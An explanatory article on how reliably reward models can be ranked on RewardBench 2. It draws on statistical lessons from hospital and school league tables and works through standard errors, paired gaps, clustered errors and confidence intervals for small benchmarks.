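# How reliably reward models can be ranked

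## Reward models, their leaderboards and the lesson of hospital and school league tables

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is or how likely people are to prefer it. Language model developers use these scores to train their systems and to choose among candidate answers. Public leaderboards rank reward models by how often each one gives the right answer the highest score on a few thousand test cases. Adjacent models often differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. Gaps that small may reflect real differences between the models, or only chance in which test cases the benchmark includes. Statisticians studied the same problem in hospital and school league tables long before anyone ranked reward models.

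### How a reward model learns and what it is for

Developers train reward models on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers. A person, another model or an automatic check picks the better answer, which is labelled "chosen", and the other is labelled "rejected". Developers usually copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

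Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the standard recipe, which rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

and training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all the pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the penalty is 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and nobody can compare two reward models by looking at the size of their scores. Benchmarks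 count correct choices instead.

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses N = 16 in its experiments. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's parameters to favour answers that score higher. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so a scoring mistake spoils only one reply, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model can learn to repeat whatever the mistake rewards.

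### From many choices to one number

The first RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest, but later benchmarks built on its format. Each test case consisted of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model's accuracy was the percentage of cases in which it scored the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would give 50%. The cases fell into chat (358), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431), plus a collection of older preference data that counted at half weight in the final average. The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0.

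A team from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and the company Cohere released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. In most of the benchmark, each prompt comes with four answers, only one of them correct, and a reward model gets credit only when it scores that answer highest, so guessing now yields 25% on these prompts. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, which leaves more room to tell strong models apart.

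The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The last column below is an own calculation from the published counts.

| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to do | Points of the final score per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer the answer without factual errors | 0.035 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the answer that obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 0.104 |
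| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution, at levels from middle school to college | 0.091 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the answer that rightly complies or rightly refuses | 0.037 |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the on-topic answer to answers written for a slightly altered prompt | 0.034 |
| Ties | 102 | Score every acceptable answer above every wrong one, where several are acceptable | about 0.163 |

Five of the six domains use plain accuracy, but Ties has its own scoring rule. A typical Ties prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and so has seven right answers. The domain score combines whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one with whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

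The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each item counts for much more in a small domain than in a large one. Precise instruction following and Ties together contain 14% of the items but account for a third of the weight in the final score. This can change the ranking. In the published table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. Weighting each domain by its number of items would put Skywork ahead, by 84.4 to 80.4 (own calculation). Neither weighting is wrong, but a reader who mainly cares about everyday questions might reasonably prefer weighting by items.

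This example uses the 21 highest-scoring models in the June 2025 paper, not the current leaderboard. An asterisk marks a language model that judges answers by following written instructions. For generative models, Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting (pick the best of four answers, or rate each answer separately) and kept each model's better result, which gives these models a slight advantage.

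| Place | Model | Focus | Factuality | Safety | Math | Precise IF | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| 2 | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b* | 96.8 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| 3 | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b* | 97.0 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| 4 | PGRM | 94.2 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
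| 5 | gemini-2.5-pro* | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| 7 | gemini-2.5-flash* | 84.1 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 57.5 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| 8 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 9 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| 10 | claude-opus-4-20250514* | 86.2 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
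| 11 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| 12 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.2 | 73.7 | 94.2 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| 13 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 77.4 | 92.2 | 73.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| 14 | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219* | 92.1 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| 15 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
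| 16 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 96.0 | 76.2 | 93.1 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| 17 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 68.8 | 91.8 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| 18 | Llama-SARM-4B | 95.6 | 68.7 | 91.8 | 64.5 | 42.8 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| 19 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 69.9 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| 20 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
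| 21 | LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 91.3 | 75.6 | 92.2 | 64.5 | 35.0 | 76.3 | 72.5 |

The averages span 11.6 points from first place to last. Twelve of the 20 gaps between neighbouring models are half a point or less, and the eight models in places 8 to 15 are within 1.4 points of one another.

### Observed scores and true scores

An item is a test case made up of a prompt, one or more better answers and one or more worse ones. A model's observed score is its accuracy on the items used to test it. Its true score is the accuracy it would have over the whole population of prompts that those items represent. The standard error is the typical difference between the two scores that results from the choice of items.

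Suppose a reward model has a true score of 80%, meaning it would pick the right answer on 80% of all prompts of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 100 of them. The standard error is 4 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), so the model might get 77 right on one set of 100 and 84 on another. A weaker model with a true score of 78%, tested on its own fresh set of 100, would finish ahead about one time in three.

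The true score depends on the population of prompts. RewardBench 2 started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking and filtering, so its items represent prompts that would pass the same process, which is a narrower class than everything people ask a chatbot.

### What statisticians found in hospitals and schools

England began publishing rankings of secondary schools by examination results in 1992, and several health authorities published death rates and other outcomes in the same decade. In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), the British statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treated the two kinds of table as one statistical problem. Their largest example covered 325 schools and colleges and 21,654 students taking A levels, the examinations at age 18. After adjusting for the students' results at 16, they estimated that about two thirds of all pairs of institutions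 could not be separated, because the gap between them was too small relative to the uncertainty in each result. They recommended using the tables only for screening, to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for a closer look.

Their medical example came from New York State, which published named surgeons' death rates after heart bypass surgery. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took the first 17 of 87 surgeons, each with between 222 and 762 operations over three years. They could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the ranking. The surgeon in last place had a death rate of 5.45%, adjusted for how ill the patients were, against a state average of 2.99%. But the surgeon's rate was based on 13 deaths in 222 operations, and its 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value 95 times in 100) ran from 2.90% to 9.32%, which includes the state average.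 The next surgeon up had a slightly lower rate, 5.14%, but had done 636 operations, enough to establish that the rate was above average.

In the New York scheme, 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought chance was a simpler explanation than the one given by the scheme's critics, who had concluded that the adjustment for patients' illness must be faulty. Surgeons of broadly similar skill will trade places by chance alone, however good the adjustment.

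League tables can be unreliable even when the differences between institutions are large, as a 1998 study of British fertility clinics showed. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter analysed 25,730 treatments at 52 clinics. Adjusted live birth rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average. The researchers then simulated 10,000 sets of true rates consistent with the data, ranked the clinics each time, and recorded how much each clinic's rank varied. Only one clinic could be placed confidently in the bottom quarter, and only five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom and had done 1,315 treatments, more than almost any other clinic, yet its rank could still lie anywhere from 15th to 36th. Southmead General ranked sixth from the top on 82 treatments,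 but it could not be placed confidently in the top half.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter also compared two successive years for the 47 clinics with data in both. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places, though the change in its birth rate could have been chance. Yet the correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.65, so the order was far from random. A table can show the broad order of a group and still be nearly useless for placing any one member exactly, especially in the middle.

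Parents who consult a school table also have to rely on results from pupils who entered the schools years before their own child will. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, measured the effect of this delay. They used a random tenth of English secondary schools with complete records, which gave 266 schools and 277,583 pupils who sat their examinations at 16 between 2002 and 2007. They adjusted for each pupil's earlier attainment and background.

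For the pupils of 2007, schools could be told apart fairly well, with 63.2% distinguishable from the average and 62.7% of the 35,245 possible pairs distinguishable from each other. This was better than in 1996, probably in part because the groups were larger. A typical school had 190 pupils in a year, while the earlier study averaged about 67 students per institution. But school performance changed over time. The correlation with the 2007 results was 0.89 for the previous year's pupils and 0.64 for those five years earlier. When Leckie and Goldstein used the 2007 results to predict those of 2014, which is about the delay a parent faces, only 3.4% of schools were distinguishable from the average, and 2.1% of pairs from each other. Even these percentages are too high, because Leckie and Goldstein had to use the five-year correlation for a seven-year gap.

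In a follow-up, *A note on 'The limitations of school league tables'*, Leckie and Goldstein (2011) based the prediction on eight years of tables instead of one. This made it only slightly more precise, because the earlier years added almost nothing once the latest year was known.

### How far the comparison carries

Much of this applies to reward models. A leaderboard also compares many units (Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100) by averaging results that are mostly yes or no. Whether a model picked the right answer is such a result, like whether a treatment led to a birth. The averages also cluster in the middle.

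Readers of reward model leaderboards also resemble readers of hospital and school league tables. In *Empirical Bayes Methods for Monitoring Health Care Quality*, a study of about 140 Dutch maternity centres, Van Houwelingen, Brand and Louis (2020) complained of an "irrepressible tendency to rank institutions". Leckie observed that English newspapers published school results without the confidence intervals that came with them. The RewardBench 2 table does not include confidence intervals.

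Published rankings also encourage people to raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. After New York began its scheme, the share of heart patients whom hospitals reported as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Reporting the condition raises a patient's expected death rate, which makes the surgeon's results look better. Malik and colleagues suspected that some developers had similarly tuned their models to the first RewardBench, because scores on the old and new versions agreed less well for other developers' models than for the models they had trained themselves.

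Reward models differ from surgeons, schools and clinics in several ways, most of which make them easier to rank fairly. Surgeons treat different patients. Among the 17 in New York, the death rate expected from the patients' condition alone ranged from 2.17% to 4.11%, so any fair table had to adjust for that difference, and critics could always dispute the adjustment. Schools also admit different pupils, and in the 1996 study the correlation between raw and adjusted results was only 0.59. Reward models on one benchmark are all scored on the same items, so their scores need no such adjustment. The number of items is also the same for each model, whereas the fertility clinics ranged from 68 treatments to 1,453, so no reward model can top the table merely because it was tested on fewer items.

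A released reward model also stays the same, while schools change their staff and pupils. Reward models therefore have no exact equivalent of the collapse that Leckie and Goldstein found in predictions for later pupils. The closest parallel is when a developer takes a model that did well on the benchmark's prompts and applies it to different prompts or uses it in a training run.

Because reward models are scored on the same items, their errors are correlated. The methods that statisticians developed for institutions (confidence intervals for ranks, shrinkage towards the average, funnel plots) usually assume uncorrelated errors. For example, *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) treats each institution's result as an independent draw around its true value. This is reasonable for the paper's 64 Dutch hospitals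 because each has its own patients. But if the 183 Math items in RewardBench 2 happen to be unusually hard, nearly every model loses points at once and the order may barely change.

Two models that get 80 and 78 of the same 100 items right might disagree on only six items, with the first model right on four and the second on two. Or they might disagree on 34, split 18 to 16. The two-point lead is less likely to be luck in the first case, though it could be luck in either. A method that assumes independent errors treats every pair roughly like the second case, so it tends to overstate the uncertainty about which model ranks higher. Telling the cases apart requires each model's result on every item, which a table of averages does not contain.

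## How large the sampling error of a benchmark score is

The published domain scores and the number of items in each domain are enough to estimate how far each score is likely to be from the true score, even without item-level results. They are also enough to set limits on the error in the difference between two models' scores.

### The error in one score

A reward model gets an item right or wrong, so count each item as 1 or 0. If the model's true score is p, the result on one randomly chosen item has variance p(1 − p). The observed score is the average of n such results, and averaging independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of that:

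SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, analysts substitute the observed score. The leader of the running example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6% on the 475 Factuality items. Its standard error is √(0.846 × 0.154 / 475), or 1.7 points, and halving that error would take four times as many items. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so the same model's score of 98.4% on Focus has a standard error of only 0.6 points, even though Focus has barely more items than Factuality.

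*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language model benchmarks in general. It treats the items as a random draw from an unlimited "super-population" of similar questions and suggests printing the standard error in brackets beneath every score. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which is 81.4 to 87.8 for the leader's Factuality score. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which averages of many independent results approximately follow, by the central limit theorem.

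### The error in an average of six domains

The final score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted average of six domain scores, so its error needs one more step. Write the average over G domains as (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G) / G. The domains contain different items, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add. Dividing a sum by G divides its standard error by G:

SE of the average = (1/G) × √( sum over domains of p(1 − p)/n )

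This calculation treats the six domains as fixed and counts only the sampling error from the choice of items within each domain. The table applies it to the top-scoring model (own calculations from the published scores and counts).

| Domain | Items | Leader's score | Standard error (points) | Share of all items | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.56 | 27% | 1% |
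| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.66 | 25% | 6% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.84 | 24% | 2% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 3.08 | 10% | 23% |
| Precise IF | 160 | 66.3 | 3.74 | 9% | 33% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.87 | 5% | 35% |

The six variances add up to 0.00422. The square root of that sum is 0.0650, and dividing by six gives 0.0108, so the leader's score of 84.1 has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% interval from 82.0 to 86.2. The other 20 models in the table have standard errors between 1.05 and 1.23 points.

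The leader's average score of 84.1 is about as precise as a plain accuracy on 1,140 items, even though the benchmark has 1,865, because so much of the average's weight comes from small domains. Precise IF and Ties hold 14% of the items but account for about two thirds of the variance, while Focus, Factuality and Safety hold three quarters of the items and account for less than a tenth of it. Adding 500 more Focus items would therefore barely improve the precision of the final score. Pooling all the items into one long test understates the error. The leader got about 88.7% of them right, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but this is the error of a different score that weights every item equally. Putting 84.1 into the one-score formula with n = 1,865 gives 0.85, which is also too small.

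The Ties figure is approximate, because the Ties score is not a plain accuracy, and it is probably too high. Miller points out that p(1 − p)/n tends to overstate the variance when an item can earn a fraction of a point, since fractional scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. Even if Ties contributed no error, the leader's standard error would still be 0.87 points. A similar caution applies to some of the language models that act as judges, because Malik and colleagues awarded half a point when such a model rated each answer separately and gave two answers the same top mark.

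### The error in a gap

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether one model is better than another, and the error in a gap differs from the error in either score. Take two models, A and B, and subtract B's result from A's on every item. The paired difference is 1 where only A was right, −1 where only B was right, and 0 where they agreed. The average of these differences is the gap between the two scores. Its variance follows from the ordinary rule for the variance of a difference:

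SE of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. It is zero when the models fail on unrelated items and positive when they tend to fail on the same ones. If the two standard errors are equal, the formula simplifies to SE × √(2(1 − r)). The gap is then 1.41 times as uncertain as a single score when r is 0, exactly as uncertain when r is 0.5, and less uncertain beyond that. (Miller's own worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the gap by a third. By Miller's formula it cuts it by half.)

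Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, because models usually agree to some extent on which questions are hard. The paper also uses an invented example to show how much the number of questions matters. A model called Galleon leads one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions and trails it by 3.1 points on 164 programming questions. The standard errors of those gaps are 0.7 and 2.1 points, so the smaller gap is very unlikely to be luck, but the larger one could easily be.

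In the running example, the leader is 2.0 points ahead of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error. A gap is usually called statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time with two equally good models. The table applies the formula within each domain and combines the six results as before (own calculations).

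| Correlation between the two models' results | Standard error of the gap (points) | z for the 2.0-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 1.51 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.9 |
| The highest that the domain scores allow | 0.73 | 2.8 |

The table includes the last row because two models with different scores must have different results on some items. On Precise IF, the leader got 106 of 160 items right and the second model got 87, so their results must differ on at least 19 items.

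If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 that falls to about 6%, and at roughly 0.55 the lead becomes significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations in Miller's invented examples range from 0.37 to 0.64, which suggests that values near 0.5 are plausible, but they were not measured on these two models. So we can't tell from the published table whether first place is secure even against second place. The lead also depends heavily on one small domain, Precise IF, where the leader got 19 more items right. Those items add 2.0 points to its final average, as much as the whole lead. Its advantages on Focus, Safety and Math roughly cancel its deficits on Factuality and Ties.

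Most gaps further down the table are smaller. A half-point gap between neighbouring models gives a z of about 0.3 if their errors are uncorrelated and about 0.4 if the correlation is 0.5.

With item-level results, nobody has to guess the correlation. Let b be the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. For a plain accuracy on n items,

SE of the gap = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

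The previous section compared two models that got 80 and 78 of the same 100 items right. If they disagree on six items, split 4 to 2, the standard error of the 2-point gap is 2.4 points. If they disagree on 34, split 18 to 16, it is 5.8 points, almost exactly what the formula for unrelated errors gives. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help show which model is better.

A benchmark's operator has these results for every model and could publish the paired standard error for every pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) computes this error for all the pairs of language models it covers.

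### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the many readers who treat overlap as a tie are too cautious. Intervals of equal width overlap until the gap between the scores exceeds 3.9 standard errors (1.96 for each model). If the models' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, and a gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold drops to about 2.0. For models with standard errors of 1.1 points, the intervals overlap up to a gap of 4.3 points, but the gap is significant from 3.0 points if the errors are independent and from 2.2 points if their correlation is 0.5.

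The third model in the running example, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, scores 80.5, with an interval from 78.4 to 82.6 that overlaps the leader's interval of 82.0 to 86.2. The leader is still probably better, because the 3.6-point gap has a standard error of 1.5 points even if the two models' errors are unrelated, which gives a z of 2.4 (own calculation). For a single pair chosen in advance, if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the gap is significant whatever the correlation between the models' errors, because the standard error of a gap is never larger than the sum of the two models' standard errors.

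Published intervals can also lead readers to trust a ranking too much, because even a narrow interval supports a ranking only if it is small compared with the gaps between scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user's stated needs. It reported 95% intervals of roughly plus or minus 3 points for six of the models, and concluded that the rankings were statistically robust because the intervals were narrow. But on the 767 arts and entertainment items, the top two models scored 66.7% and 66.1%, the fifth scored 61.0%, and only the sixth, at 48.6%, was clearly separated from the rest.

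If the sampling errors are treated as independent, 8 of the 10 pairs among those top five do not differ significantly (own calculation). The fifth model does differ significantly from each of the top two, although its interval overlaps with both of theirs. Because the models judged the same answers, a paired analysis would probably separate a few more pairs.

A gap that is not statistically significant does not show that two models are equal. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for the leader's margin over the second model runs from about 1 point behind to 5 points ahead. That range includes zero, but also differences that a developer choosing a reward model would care about.

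### Items that share a source

All the formulas so far treat items as independent. Many benchmarks contain related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. A single error in interpreting a passage may cause a model to miss every question about it, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

The remedy is a clustered standard error. For each pair of items in the same group, multiply together how far each result lies from the overall average, and add up these products. When results within a group tend to go the same way, the sum is positive and the error grows:

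clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum over all such pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the results on two different items in the same group, s̄ is the overall score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If results within a group do not correlate, the added sum is close to zero and the formula gives nearly the same result as the ordinary one. If they correlate perfectly, each group counts as a single item.

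Miller measured the effect on real results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | What the groups are | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |

MGSM has 2,500 items built from 250 questions. A ratio of 1.88 means they give only about as much precision as 700 independent items (own calculation). The same correction works for gaps between models' scores, using the paired differences in place of the scores.

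RewardBench 2 uses each prompt once and counts its four answers as a single item, which avoids the most obvious form of dependence between results. Splitting each item into three comparisons of the correct answer with a wrong one would reintroduce that dependence. It would triple the number of results without tripling the information, because all three comparisons share a prompt and a correct answer.

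Related items are a bigger concern in other reward model benchmarks. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench all reuse prompts from the first RewardBench, with changes of style, wording or language. When several versions of one prompt count towards the same score, the sampling error should be estimated by treating them as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrased questions with the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats, and measures how much the result varies. It draws each question together with all its paraphrases.

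### When there are too few items for the normal approximation

When a benchmark has few items, each one moves the score a lot, and the error bar itself can be wrong. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that a single question moves the score by 3.3 and 2.5 points on two popular mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions. The usual confidence interval is reliable only if these steps are small enough to treat the score as normally distributed, and if the observed score is close enough to the true one to replace it in the standard error formula. Both conditions may not hold with few items, especially when the score is near 100%. If a model gets all of 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero, even though its true score could be below 100%.

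Miller accepts the normal approximation wherever a benchmark has "a large number of questions", and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less often than they should have.

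Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval collects every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that p itself would imply. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian alternative first treats every true accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. In practice, this interval is nearly the same as the Wilson interval. For 46 right answers out of 47, the Wilson interval runs from 88.9% to 99.6% and the Bayesian one from 88.9% to 99.5%.

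*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because one part of its test data has only 47 pairs. The table compares normal and Wilson intervals for two hypothetical results on 47 pairs and for two of the leader's domain scores (own calculations).

| Right answers | Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 47 | 97.9 | 93.7 to 102.0 | 88.9 to 99.6 |
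| 47 of 47 | 100 | 100 to 100 | 92.4 to 100 |
| 106 of 160 (leader, Precise IF) | 66.3 | 58.9 to 73.6 | 58.6 to 73.1 |
| 487 of 495 (leader, Focus) | 98.4 | 97.3 to 99.5 | 96.8 to 99.2 |

The normal interval is badly wrong for the two small sets, where it extends above 100% or has zero width. It is off by at most half a point on the leader's domains.

Despite the title *Don't Use the CLT*, Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works with thousands of items, and they decline to name a cutoff. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and work as well on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to risk using the approximation. That seems right for single domains. They also argue that a large benchmark made of different sub-tasks should count as several small ones. RewardBench 2 fits that description well, since three of its six domains have fewer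 than 200 items.

The choice hardly matters for the six-domain average, though. Using the variance of each domain's Beta distribution leaves the leader's standard error at 1.08 points (own calculation). Most of the variance comes from Math, Precise IF and Ties, where the leader scores well below 100%, and adding up errors from six domains brings the total closer to a bell curve.

Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets, such as the items in a small domain, the normal interval for a paired difference misses the true value too often, as it does for a single score. They recommend a Bayesian version that estimates the correlation between the two models along with their accuracies. The legal study uses a simpler method, McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to be right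 on each of those items, so the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

On Precise IF, the leader got 106 items right and the second model got 87. If their errors were unrelated, only the leader would be right on about 48 items, and only the second model on about 29. If each of those 77 items were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time (own calculation). The evidence for the leader is stronger if the models' errors overlap more, but weaker than 4% suggests if Precise IF was picked after seeing that it had the largest gap of the six.

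## Variation that the sampling error leaves out

The standard errors in the previous section estimate how much a score would change if the benchmark contained different items of the same kind. They don't include variation from the choice of the six domains, the labels that mark one answer as correct, the training run that produced the model or, for language models acting as judges, the wording of their instructions. Changing any of these could also reorder the leaderboard.

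### What an error bar generalises to

An error bar depends on which unit the analyst treats as randomly drawn. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed how much this choice matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They compared 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. They tested each pair of models by dividing the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where n is the number of units and s is the spread of the differences across those units. Changing the unit changes the standard error but not the average difference. They then used these tests to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model.

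| Unit | Number of units | Ranges of possible ranks | What the result generalises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Clearly separate | Only these subjects, questions and wordings |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Clearly separate | New wordings of the same questions |
| Subject | 57 | Overlap; three models could each be fourth from the top | New subjects with their own questions |

Using single answers as the unit treats 100 wordings of one question as 100 independent results, which makes the error look far too small. The models' relative strengths vary more from subject to subject than from wording to wording, which helps explain the overlap in the last row. On clinical knowledge, for example, several groups of models could be told apart, while on virology nearly all 15 models were level. Having fewer units does not fully explain the overlap, because the ranks stayed clear when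 Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the wording analysis with only 57 wordings.

With enough units, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted two models as different only if the gap exceeded 2 points, the ranges overlapped for all three units.

Rerunning a model on the same items can give a misleadingly small estimate of error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, ran one model with three random seeds and found standard deviations below half a point on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using these figures to compare models, because every run used the same items.

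### Are the six domains a sample?

In the running example, the leader beats the second model by 11.9 points on Precise IF, 5.4 on Safety, 4.9 on Math and 1.6 on Focus. It trails by 2.6 on Factuality and 8.9 on Ties. If the domains are the units, the sample is only these six differences. Their average is 2.05 and their standard deviation is 7.2, so the standard error is 7.2/√6, or 2.9 points, and t (the average divided by its standard error) is 0.7 (own calculation). Six units give a poor estimate of the spread, so the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 5.5 points behind to 9.6 ahead.

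Changing the unit affects the rest of the table too. The leader is significantly ahead of 19 of the other 20 models when items are the units, even if the models' errors are unrelated, but of only eight when domains are the units (own calculations, testing each pair separately). Two models that trail the leader by about 8.8 points on average show why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails in every domain, by between 2.6 and 14.0 points, which gives a t of 5.0. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 trails by 28.8 points on Precise IF but is slightly ahead on Safety and Ties, which gives a t of only 2.0.

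There are good reasons not to treat the six domains as a sample. Malik and colleagues chose them deliberately, reworking three from older benchmarks and adding three new ones, so they were not drawn from any obvious population. A developer who needs exactly these six skills can treat them as fixed. Six domains are also too few to check whether the differences follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes.

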